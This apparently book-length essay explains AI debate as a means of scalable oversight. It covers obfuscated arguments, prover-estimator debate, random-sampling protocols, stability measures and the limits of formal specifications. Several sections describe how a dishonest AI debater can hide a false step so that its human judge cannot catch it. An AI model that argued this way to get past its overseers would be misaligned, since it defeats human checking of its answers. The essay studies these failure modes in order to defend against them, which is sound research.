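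She then picks another unsettled statement, B, and defends "A" with two claims, "if B, then A" and the claim that this conditional implies A. She defends "if A, then F" in the same way, using a third statement, C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Another round produces eight claims, and still only one is false.

The proofs in the 2018 paper had made Barnes and colleagues fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, and in their earlier work on the trials they had concentrated on less exact reasoning.

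### Why the 2018 theorem misses the problem

Those proofs do not cover obfuscation because they assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. An unlimited Bob factors RSA-2048 and picks the right interval every time. Irving and colleagues' theorem describes optimal play, which in this example means factoring. Barnes told Filan that Irving and colleagues had already recognised in their 2018 paper that optimal play could be computationally intractable. The new observation was that people could create such situations in ordinary language, with arguments the judge could not easily tell from honest ones.

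Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that models could think efficiently about problems whose full explanation in human terms was exponentially long, and that debaters would explain only the parts the judge needed to see. They later decided this was too optimistic. They argue that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the verifier may use random numbers. A single prover can establish such a conclusion by writing out one proof of reasonable length. Debate could still reduce the work of checking that proof, but it would no longer cover all of PSPACE.

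Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument. To claim that 323 is prime because nothing divides it, she would have to record all 16 divisions, and Bob could find the false one by repeating them. The same argument for RSA-2048 would be too long for her to write out, so she could not use it. Bob therefore never has to search an argument much longer than one Alice could produce.

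But a complete argument can take a great deal of work to produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. In a debate that expands only disputed points, a reviewer might question one function, then one step in it, then the version of a library that the step uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program. In doubly-efficient debate, the system would have to document in advance how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

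### Short for the AI, long for the person

Expanding only the disputed steps greatly reduces how much Alice has to write if, as Brown-Cohen and Irving assume, people need a much longer version of a computation than an AI system does. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. If Alice writes her own 1,000 steps and then expands the one Bob disputes, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third level of explanation, she would write 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

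The saving depends on whether Bob can recognise a false step in its short form. He can do so in an honest argument built from things the model knows, because he is a copy of the same model. But Alice can include steps that neither copy can evaluate, such as a claim that a given interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. If one of her 1,000 steps is false and Bob can't tell which, he has to expand all of them, which brings the total back to a million.

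Barnes and Christiano describe the same gap between experts and laypeople. Experts can often justify being 90% confident in an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The experts' concepts make short arguments possible, and experts may trust those concepts because of long experience. When a dishonest debater builds an argument from other concepts, the experts' knowledge may not help them find the flaw.

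A rule of thumb learned from training data, like the radiology model's, is also hard to defend in a debate. Barnes told Filan that a debater could claim that its rule worked well on the first half of the data and equally well on the second, and an opponent who disagreed would have to say which half the claim was wrong about. But a model normally has no record of how a rule performed on each training example, so even without any attempt to obfuscate, neither debater could narrow the dispute to a single example.

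### How common are they outside mathematics?

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might be general because their recipe didn't depend on any special feature of physics. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes further and calls obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that debaters may come to rely on it. Its evidence is that obfuscation emerged naturally in the 2020 trials. The debaters in those trials were people deliberately defending wrong answers, not trained models. But training also favours arguments that win, so if a model found an argument for a false answer with a 99.9% success rate, training would do little to discourage it.

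The experimental evidence is limited, however. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can reliably produce obfuscated arguments. The team had written a number of them and judged that a practised debater could produce more, but had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Honest debaters might also have done better with different arguments, such as ones based on several independent lines of evidence.

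Factoring is also probably an unusually favourable case for a liar. Knowing that a number is composite tells Bob almost nothing about what its factors are. Facts about an iceberg are more closely connected. A false claim about how much water it displaces has implications for its weight and the pressure beneath it, and Bob may know enough about one of these to recognise that the claim is wrong. To obfuscate successfully, Alice needs many claims that sound relevant but that the debaters' other knowledge doesn't help them settle. Nobody has established how often she could find enough of them in medicine, law or engineering.

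*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* raises the hope that relevant problems either can be checked formally or have conclusions that survive a few errors. One wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, but debaters could write proofs in a language such as Lean and let a computer check them. Scientific conclusions usually rest on many pieces of noisy evidence, so a single mistake seldom overturns them. If a conclusion is wrong only when a large share of the evidence is wrong, Bob has a good chance of finding a flaw at random, because Alice cannot support a wrong conclusion with just one false claim among thousands.

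Barnes and Christiano similarly thought that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is correct unless it has many flaws. But they were less hopeful that such arguments are common, and believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

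## Arguments that survive small errors

Two debate protocols published since 2025 depend on many conclusions surviving a few errors in the arguments for them. Under both, a dishonest Alice can no longer protect herself by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it, but an honest Alice can't use an argument that a single mistake could overturn. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob gives probabilities for Alice's smaller claims, and she has to find fault with his probabilities. In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Bob picks one of her claims at random, with odds that depend on the structure of her argument.

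### Alice has to find the error

A prover-estimator debate starts with Alice's answer to the question and Bob's probability that the correct answer is "yes". Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim under discussion into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
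4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives each smaller claim a provisional answer, and a rule agreed beforehand combines these into an answer to the larger claim. If this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims for the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim directly. Alice then gains or loses depending on how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer and whether she named the right direction.

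In the debates described so far, Bob had to find a false step in Alice's argument. Here Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, so Bob wins if neither of them can find the false step.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime. She splits the possible divisors into four intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives "prime" a probability of zero. He has no idea which interval contains the factor, so he gives each of her four claims a probability of 3/4 and adds that exactly one of them is false. These probabilities are consistent with his zero, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit. She can still pick an interval and argue that 3/4 is too low. If the judge can check that interval, she gains 1/4 in the three cases out of four where she is right, and loses 3/4 in the case where the interval contains the factor.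 On average she gains nothing, and to do better she would have to know where the factor is.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a similar example from code review, in which a programmer puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without being able to say where, and the programmer may not know either. Bob can express this doubt by giving low probabilities to claims that parts of the function work. An honest Alice would answer with tests that show the parts working, while an Alice who has only written something unreadable can't tell which of Bob's probabilities are too low.

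### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob could also be the one lying, by giving low probabilities to true claims. To protect an honest Alice, the theorem requires her arguments to be *stable*. A split into smaller claims is ρ-stable if the combined answer has at most a ρ · ε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If ρ is 4, a 1% chance of error in each part can cause at most a 4% chance of error in the whole. The Lipschitz constant K in doubly-efficient debate limits errors in a similar way, but it describes a whole procedure whose judgements vary independently. ρ applies to a single split and has to hold even if the errors coincide in the most damaging way.

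The rewards depend on ρ and on d, the number of rounds of splitting. Alice receives a starting reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. The stakes then rise by a factor of ρ each round, from 1/ρ^d to 1 in the last round.

Suppose there is one round of splitting and ρ is 4. Alice truthfully claims that most papers on a subject support a statistical method, and she splits this into one claim per paper. If Bob honestly gives her main claim a probability of 100%, she receives only the starting reward of 1/16.

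If Bob lies and gives the claim 20%, Alice's starting reward drops to 0.0125 on average. She says that 20% is too low. If Bob then tells the truth about the papers, the majority comes out as "yes", 80 points above the 20% he gave, and with a stake of 1/4, Alice gains 0.2. He can instead stay consistent with his lie by making the majority come out as "no" 80% of the time. Because the split is 4-stable, he then has to be wrong by at least 20 points about some paper. Alice picks that paper, the judge agrees with her, and with a stake of 1 she gains at least 0.2. Either way she ends up with at least 0.2125, more than three times her reward if Bob had been honest.

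Suppose her conclusion depends on all 99 papers being right. Bob can give it a 20% probability and say there is an 80% chance that one paper is wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. His figures are consistent, and each paper still gets 99.2%. When Alice picks a paper and the judge finds it correct, she gains only 0.008, for a total of about 0.02, so Bob has profited by lying about a true claim. Setting ρ to 99 would restore the guarantee, but the starting reward would shrink to 1/9,801.

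The definition of stability has changed since the protocol first appeared in June 2025. In a comment below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes read the original definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in any of its parts. The first preprint's definition led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects that error using the definition above.

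### A guarantee on average

The completeness half of the theorem covers an Alice who knows the correct answer to every smaller claim she might raise and whose splits are all ρ-stable. Her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The soundness half states that for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

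If Alice answers 70% of questions correctly, she gets at most η more than 70% of the honest reward. Bob can make η smaller by computing more.

Soundness requires neither stability nor that either debater be able to answer the smaller claims. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may fail to establish something true, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing from the instability. In this sense, instability reduces usefulness but not safety. Developers can also detect the failure, because Alice's average reward stays below the known honest level.

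*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* combines the two halves into a result about training. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. If Alice commits first and both play close to their best, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, or more than 95% for ε = 1%. The result assumes that her knowledge of the answers and the stability of her splits each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For the same ε, with ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, this is one question in 25,600.

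The bound is only an average over the fixed distribution of questions, so Alice may be right 95% of the time and still be wrong about every question of some rare type. The paper conjectures that an average-case analysis is necessary, but the protocol of Li and colleagues avoids one.

Bob's strategy exists, but the proof doesn't give developers a way to compute it. The construction starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Each step takes a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that can distinguish his probabilities from the truth on average, and adjusts the probabilities to defeat it. After a limited number of adjustments no such test remains, so Alice's bets do no better than chance. Nobody can carry out this construction for a hard problem, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof shows only that the resulting Bob would be a fairly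 small circuit that can consult Alice's strategy.

"Fairly small" also assumes that Alice splits each claim into only a few parts. The circuit's size is proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where q is the number of parts and n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) is 32,768 for five parts and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers. In a comment on the post, the researcher Jacob Pfau wondered whether critics might find the existence of such circuits too weak a result to matter in practice. For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a nearly best response.

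Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem is about debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. He expects that a stronger Alice could steer through arguments in ways Bob couldn't defend against.

Barnes admired the formal work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's title "a bit misleading". The protocol doesn't solve the examples from the post in which she and Christiano described obfuscation. She had always thought of the problem as one of completeness, because a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then reject honest arguments too.

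### Measuring how fragile an argument is

The second protocol needs a way to calculate ρ from an argument. Complexity theorists already had one, called *fractional block sensitivity*. According to Kulkarni and Tal's *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2016), Tal and a separate group, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, introduced it independently. Up to a constant factor, it equals the number of positions a randomised verifier has to check in an untrusted proof, which Aaronson had already defined.

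Alice answers a series of smaller claims, and a rule combines her answers into a result. A *sensitive block* is a set of these claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would change the result. If her conclusion requires all 99 papers to be right and she says they are, each paper is a sensitive block on its own. If it requires only 50 and she says 66 are right, reversing one answer doesn't change the result, but any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block because reversing them would leave only 49.

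Now give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, such that for each smaller claim i, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

fbs = max Σ_B w_B, where Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every i.

This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and every linear program has a *dual* with the same optimal value. The dual here puts weights on the claims instead of the blocks. Each claim i gets a weight t_i of zero or more, every sensitive block must contain claims with a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to make the overall total as small as possible:

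fbs = min Σ_i t_i, where Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

In a debate, the block weights can show that an argument is too fragile. If it isn't, Bob can use the claim weights to decide where to look. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ, so the two protocols can handle the same arguments.

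### Picking a claim at random

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and answers all of them. If the agreed rule does not turn these answers into her answer to the larger claim, she loses at once. Bob then calculates the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it exceeds the limit ρ, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i, and the next round is about that claim. After d rounds, the judge decides the one remaining claim.

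If Alice's original answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The proof follows her false answer down through the splits:

1. Some of Alice's answers to the smaller claims must be wrong. If they were all right, the rule would give the correct answer to the larger claim, but it gives her false one.
2. Reversing exactly the wrong answers would make them all correct, and the result would change. The claims she answered wrongly therefore form a sensitive block.
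3. Every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and all the claims together have a total weight of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrongly answered claim with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. Alice now has to defend a false answer to that claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits, the chance that she is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρ^d. The judge then sees that her last answer is wrong.

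If Alice is honest and has a sufficiently stable argument, she wins every time, whatever Bob does. Developers can therefore run the debate repeatedly and reject her answer the first time she loses.

Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on Alice's claims, but he doesn't have to know which of them are false. The guarantee therefore holds even if Alice is far more capable than he is, which Irving did not expect of prover-estimator debate. A program could do the calculation and the random draw, although Bob can improve the odds by going straight to a claim he recognises as false. The protocols of Chen and colleagues, which need no opponent, rely on a similar condition. If a fraction ε of wrong answers can't change the result of a computation, its fractional block sensitivity is at most on the order of 1/ε.

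The guarantee also holds for each question separately rather than on average. Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy in this protocol, so neither debater can do better by switching strategies, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect having a dominant strategy to make training more stable, though neither paper tests its protocol by training models.

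For a complicated rule, the calculation may be hard because there can be nearly 2^q sensitive blocks, each adding a condition to the linear program. Simple rules such as a majority vote treat all the claims alike, so the weights follow from counting.

### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that does social science research. The agent claims that a statistical modelling assumption is justified, and its overseers would accept this if most published papers in the area were correct and supported the assumption. Suppose the area has 99 published papers. Each smaller claim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

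If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her but at most half do, then she has falsely claimed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds and finds a false claim with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, so ρ is 4. If she claims exactly 66 papers out of 99, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, and ρ is slightly lower, about 3.9.

If she claims the support of only 50 papers, a single false claim is enough to give her a false majority. Bob may have to check all 50 to find it, so ρ is 50. If the rule requires all 99 papers to support her, ρ is 99.

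The differences grow quickly when the argument has several levels. Suppose Alice defends each claim about a paper with 99 smaller claims, and each of those with 99 more. The tree then splits at three levels and has 970,299 claims at the bottom.

| Alice's claim at each split | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
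| Two thirds are true, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 2.9 million |

Each debate ends with one human judgement. In the first row, 191 judgements are enough to check an argument with nearly a million parts. In the last row, judging every part of the argument once would take about a third as many human judgements as the debates would.

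Sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as the rule. Suppose a conclusion requires all 99 papers to be right, and Alice argues that it fails because paper 40 is wrong and the rest are right. Her argument is overturned only if her answer about paper 40 is reversed, so the fractional block sensitivity is 1 and Bob knows exactly where to look. Such a conclusion is therefore hard to defend in this protocol, but a debater who knows which paper is wrong can refute it easily.

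An argument that fails if any step is wrong stays just as fragile when it is split over several rounds. Alice could replace a list of 1,024 steps that must all be right with ten rounds of halving. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but ten of them still produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, so Bob's chance of finding a single error is the same as before. Developers therefore have to limit the number of rounds as well as ρ. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, Alice could divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into at most 64 intervals. Each would still contain around 2¹⁰¹⁸ numbers, far too many for the judge to check, so she couldn't complete the argument.

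### Why no protocol does better

Li and colleagues also prove that a better way of choosing claims would not help much. They consider a checker that can see the whole tree of claims at once, talk to Alice without limit, and choose each question to the human oracle based on earlier answers. This checker represents the judge and an honest Bob working together. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that gives the right verdict with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d questions.

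With three levels and a ρ of 4, the checker needs at least 52 questions to be right 90% of the time. The random protocol needs 147 debates to catch a lie with the same probability. If every claim in the tree has to be true, the minimum is about 776,000 questions.

The proof uses the weights on sensitive blocks as probabilities for drawing one block of bottom-level claims at random. Reversing the human answers to all the claims in the drawn block changes the correct verdict. Any single question has a chance of at most 1 in ρ^d of falling in that block, so a checker that asks m questions touches it with probability at most m/ρ^d. When m is small compared with ρ^d, there is some block that the checker almost always misses, and reversing the answers in that block leaves the checker's verdict nearly the same although the correct one has changed. Chang and colleagues used the same idea against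 single provers when they changed an oracle's answer to a question that the verifier hardly ever asked.

The lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks people only one question, because the bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate would still take one human judgement for the tree of papers, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims to find the false one. Models answer most of their own questions by predicting what people would say, so the bound mainly limits how much work the debaters can save.

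The bound also applies only to a given way of splitting the claim, and another argument for the same conclusion may be less fragile. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, since answering a repeated question would settle several claims at once. Most importantly, the proof treats human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could open the box the way sum-check opens a formula, because this would require something like reading the code of human judgement. They hope that a weaker relaxation of the assumption might help, or that Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

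### Exact chains and converging evidence

An argument can therefore be informal and still survive small errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* names empirical science and legal argument as areas where ρ may be small, because people in those fields often weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence. Alice's argument that 323 is prime was fragile, even though the claim is exact.

A long contract is both informal and fragile. If a careful reader has to approve each of 10,000 passages, ρ is 10,000, and the newer protocols save nothing compared with doubly-efficient debate.

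The paper suggests proving mathematical claims in Lean and debating the others. This division could also apply within a single argument. Suppose the social science agent claims that its estimate of an effect is unbiased. Part of its argument is a theorem that the method gives unbiased estimates under three assumptions, and the other part is evidence that the survey data satisfy them. The proof may take hundreds of exact steps, but once Lean accepts it, Bob has no step left to challenge. The debate can then concentrate on the data, where several independent checks might support the same conclusion.

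Lean also removes Alice's advantage in the factoring example, because she can't write a valid proof that RSA-2048 is prime. But since she has to prove her mathematical claims, she also can't use true ones that she is unable to prove. Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to judge whether "unbiased" in that statement means what the researchers meant by it.

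Some arguments that look fragile may have stable versions. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a construction, based on a method of von Neumann's, that replaces single pieces of evidence with majority votes among many. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten facts, and each piece of evidence about a fact is right 90% of the time. Using one piece of evidence per fact gets all ten facts right only 35% of the time, while using the majority of five independent pieces per fact gets all ten right 92% of the time.

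But as with the contract that 101 people judged, a dishonest Alice can concentrate her false answers, here by putting three on the same fact. Under the corrected definition of stability, which allows for concentrated errors, the votes even raise ρ from 10 to about 17. Voting helps only if the pieces of evidence fail independently, which they don't if they share a source or a bias. The paper acknowledges that the protocol doesn't check for independence, and that safety depends on independence when debaters use votes to make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether someone who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could even tell if they are independent.

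Irving lists two requirements besides stability. The argument must be compact, because each extra level multiplies the work by up to ρ, and Alice must know the answers to her own smaller claims. Without the second requirement, almost any claim would have a stable argument in principle. As in sum-check, one could turn the claim into a statement about polynomials, where a single error shows up at almost every point. But each value may depend on an enormous number of answers, such as the lawyer's verdicts on every possible contract, and no real Alice could compute it.

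Nobody knows how much of a model's knowledge can be supported by arguments that are both compact and stable. Barnes finds exceptions easy to think of but suggests that they may be rare. One example she gives, from Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. It may know what a sentence means without being able to give a short argument for its translation. She also sees some hope in a protocol that could detect when a debate follows the debaters' own understanding in a way that would let them quickly recognise which branch contained a flaw. The judge could then accept some arguments that are long and fragile when written out for people.

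To test how often stable arguments exist, Pfau proposes questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't settle the question by checking the mathematics. An honest debater would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau finds it hard to say what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

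### The rule has to be valid

All the calculations of ρ assume a rule that combines the answers to the smaller claims into an answer to the larger one. Li and colleagues call this rule a *one-step aggregator* and assume that all parties agree on it before the debate. It takes the larger claim, the smaller claims and their answers as input. If it rejects a proposed split, the debater who proposed the split loses. If it accepts the split, correct answers to the smaller claims must always produce the correct answer to the larger one.

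The aggregator can use different formulas for different claims, as long as the larger claim and the list of parts determine which formula applies. For example, it could take a majority vote for claims about a literature and require every step to be right for a calculation. Alice can then choose how to split her claim during the debate without also choosing how her answers are counted.

Li and colleagues also require that people can easily verify the validity of any split the aggregator accepts. The aggregator may reject valid splits that are hard to verify, provided it accepts most of the obvious ones. The requirement protects the judge from a split that only Alice understands, but it excludes any argument whose logic people can't follow, however good its evidence.

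This condition is hard to meet for informal claims. Suppose the rule is that a modelling assumption is justified if most papers in the area are correct and support it. Alice could list 99 favourable papers and leave out 200 others, so the aggregator has to reject incomplete lists, and someone has to define the area. Even a complete list may mislead if journals seldom publish papers that find problems with the assumption. All of Alice's answers could then be true, with a large majority and a low ρ, and the assumption would still be unjustified. Bob could sample papers indefinitely without finding a lie, because the error would be in the rule both debaters accepted at the start.

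## Is this the right design, objective or dataset?

Debaters can apply the paper-counting rule faithfully and still reach the wrong verdict on the modelling assumption, because journals may rarely publish papers that count against the assumption. Deciding whether the rule suits its purpose requires a *judgement of rightness*, which is a judgement about whether a design, objective or dataset is the right one for what people want from it. This differs from checking that something meets its *specification*, a written statement of what it is supposed to do.

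The argument that debate's guarantee extends to such judgements has four premises:

1. Debate establishes whether M^O(x) = 1, where M is the agreed procedure, O stands for human judgement and x is the input.
2. "Is x right for its purpose?" has the same answer as M^O(x), for some M that people can fix beforehand.
3. O answers the small questions at the end of the debate correctly.
4. The claim splits into smaller claims in a stable way, and the debaters can find the split.

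If all four hold, a debate gives the correct answer about rightness with the probability stated in the theorem. The theorems themselves prove that debate establishes M^O(x). Mistaken judges and fragile arguments can spoil a debate about any subject, but a debate about rightness also needs a suitable M.

The premise is useful only if people can choose M, and have good reason to trust it, before they know what it will return. The claim that such an M merely exists is trivially true. If the question is whether a supermarket should put a painkiller on open shelves, either the procedure "answer yes" or the procedure "answer no" gives the right answer. For a hundred drugs, a list of the hundred right answers would do, but nobody could pick out that list without already knowing the answers.

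### Long reflection as a procedure

M can describe how people would form an opinion instead of defining rightness. For the painkiller, M might assemble forty people, give them the evidence on liver damage, let them question experts, have them write down and discuss every consideration any of them thinks relevant, and take a vote. They repeat this until two votes in a row agree. Each step is either clerical or a question to a person. Anyone who thinks people can find out whether the drug should be on sale will probably expect a long, orderly inquiry like this to succeed.

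A central claim of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that if "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify the solution to a problem, a debate can verify it with a constant amount of human judgement. The debaters predict how the inquiry would go, so nobody has to hold it, even if each of the forty people would need 1,000 hours. The question about interviewing Eve becomes manageable in the same way, because it requires a description of how a good hiring committee would decide rather than a list of the applicants who deserve an interview.

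However, as with the caffeine meta-analysis, the inquiry has to reach a clear result. Forty other people, or the same forty hearing the evidence in a different order, might vote the other way. M can prescribe the order, but someone then has to justify that choice.

Length alone doesn't make an inquiry reliable either. Forty people who share a false belief about the liver may still share it after a thousand hours. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, writes H for the human and states the assumption as "M(H) is safe". This requires M to ask enough questions to overcome random mistakes and, where people are systematically wrong, to ask different questions that avoid the error. The post calls this "a lot to ask of M".

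### Who chooses the procedure?

Someone has to pick the forty people, the questions they discuss and the rule for stopping. A panel of pharmacists might give most weight to overdoses, and a panel of customers to easy access. A debate can establish what either panel would conclude, but choosing which panel should decide whether the supermarket stocks the drug requires another judgement of rightness. The manager could hand that choice to a further procedure that takes M as its input, but would then have to choose that procedure.

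Asking each procedure to assess itself doesn't help. Pharmacists may conclude that pharmacists should decide, and customers that customers should.

Agreement between procedures helps. If pharmacists, customers and hospital doctors would all approve the drug, the manager doesn't have to choose among them, and M can be the instruction to consult all three and answer "yes" only if all three approve. Someone still selected the three groups, but the selection matters less when very different groups reach the same verdict. When careful groups disagree, which is often when people most want help, the answer depends on the choice of M.

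A defender of debate can fairly object that this regress applies to every way of making decisions. A manager who decides without AI also relies on a procedure that cannot be justified by an endless series of further procedures. So do courts and scientific journals, and nobody concludes that their verdicts are worthless. Debate can therefore do as well as the best procedure people would have accepted anyway. But the theorem's error rate is only the chance that the verdict differs from M's. If M has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, repeating the debate a thousand times does not reduce that chance.

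Debate is therefore most useful where M is much easier to judge than the claim. A person who can't tell whether a drug damages the liver can still see that a randomised trial is a better test than a salesman's word. For other claims, choosing M takes almost as much insight as working out the answer.

### When Alice proposes the standard

One reply to the regress is to let Alice propose and justify a plan, while the developers fix only the general instruction to check that people would approve every step. In the painkiller example, Alice would propose criteria for stocking a drug, argue that they fit the supermarket's purpose, and apply them. The developers could use the same instruction for every question, so they would have to choose an M only once.

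This is an improvement, because people can often recognise good criteria that they could not have written. Bob can attack any criterion that people would reject, but he has more trouble with criteria that are missing. If Alice's plan covers liver damage and price but ignores small children, who might mistake the tablets for sweets, Bob has no false step to attack. The developers can also make Alice assert that the plan leaves out nothing important. Bob can then point out the risk to children, and people can judge whether it matters. This doesn't help with a consideration that neither debater mentions, or one that people wrongly dismiss.

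A second weakness is that people might approve two plans that lead to opposite answers, as with the six-week and ten-week minimums in the caffeine example. Developers can test for this by running another debate in which Alice argues that the supermarket should not stock the drug. If she can win both debates honestly, step-by-step approval doesn't settle the question. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the two claims define different languages and the same drug can belong to both. If she wins only one, the result is better evidence, but it still depends on how hard she looked for a good plan in the other debate. If she prefers one answer, she has little reason to look for a plan that supports the other.

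### Meeting the specification

Computer scientists argued over a similar gap long before AI debate. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis criticised program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result in their own work, and that nobody will do this for the long, dull proofs written about programs. They also pointed out that an informal step must connect a formal program to the informal need it serves.

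In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that a proof can cover a program as an abstract object but not what a physical computer does when it runs the program. Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about hardware.

The complaint that proofs are long and dull matters much less now that software such as Lean can check them, but turning what a user wants into a formal specification is still an informal step. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a verifier could prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Even then, a program could meet the specification but sort names by first name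 when the user wanted them sorted by surname.

In a debate, M serves as the specification. Unlike the specification in the sorting example, M can include the step "ask the user whether this is the order they wanted", so some of the informal need enters through O, but somebody still has to think of that step. Fetzer's point also applies, because a debate about a drug relies on reports of trials, and its verdict holds for the drug only as far as those reports are accurate.

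### Theorems proved as written

M comes closest to perfect in mathematics, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Even there, people have proved something other than what they meant to prove. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI systems have solved several of them since late 2025.

Problem 728 is to find how large a + b − n can be if a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. Without further conditions the answer is trivial. If b equals n, both products are a! · n!, and a + b − n equals a, which can be as large as one likes. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such cases, but the website's statement of the problem was vague.

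Sothanaphan (2026) recounts what followed in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof from Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, which had worked from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem. Participants in the website's forum discussed what Erdős had intended and agreed that the proof was a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could cover the version they had now identified, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a proof of that version, which rules out the trivial case by keeping a and b below a fixed fraction of n. Both proofs were formally valid, but the second counted as a solution because the forum had decided which version of the problem to accept, and it did so only after seeing a proof of another version.

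*Formal Conjectures* (2026) shows how often such mismatches occur in a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, compiled by a team from Google DeepMind and several universities. The team distinguishes mistakes in translating an accurate text, texts that omit details mathematicians take for granted, and texts that don't express what their author intended. A mistake in the text itself is the hardest for a Lean expert to fix, because comparing the Lean version with the text won't reveal it. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. The answer is trivially "no" if one such power divides every value of f. Several attempts to write the problem in Lean led to a new wording that excludes this case.

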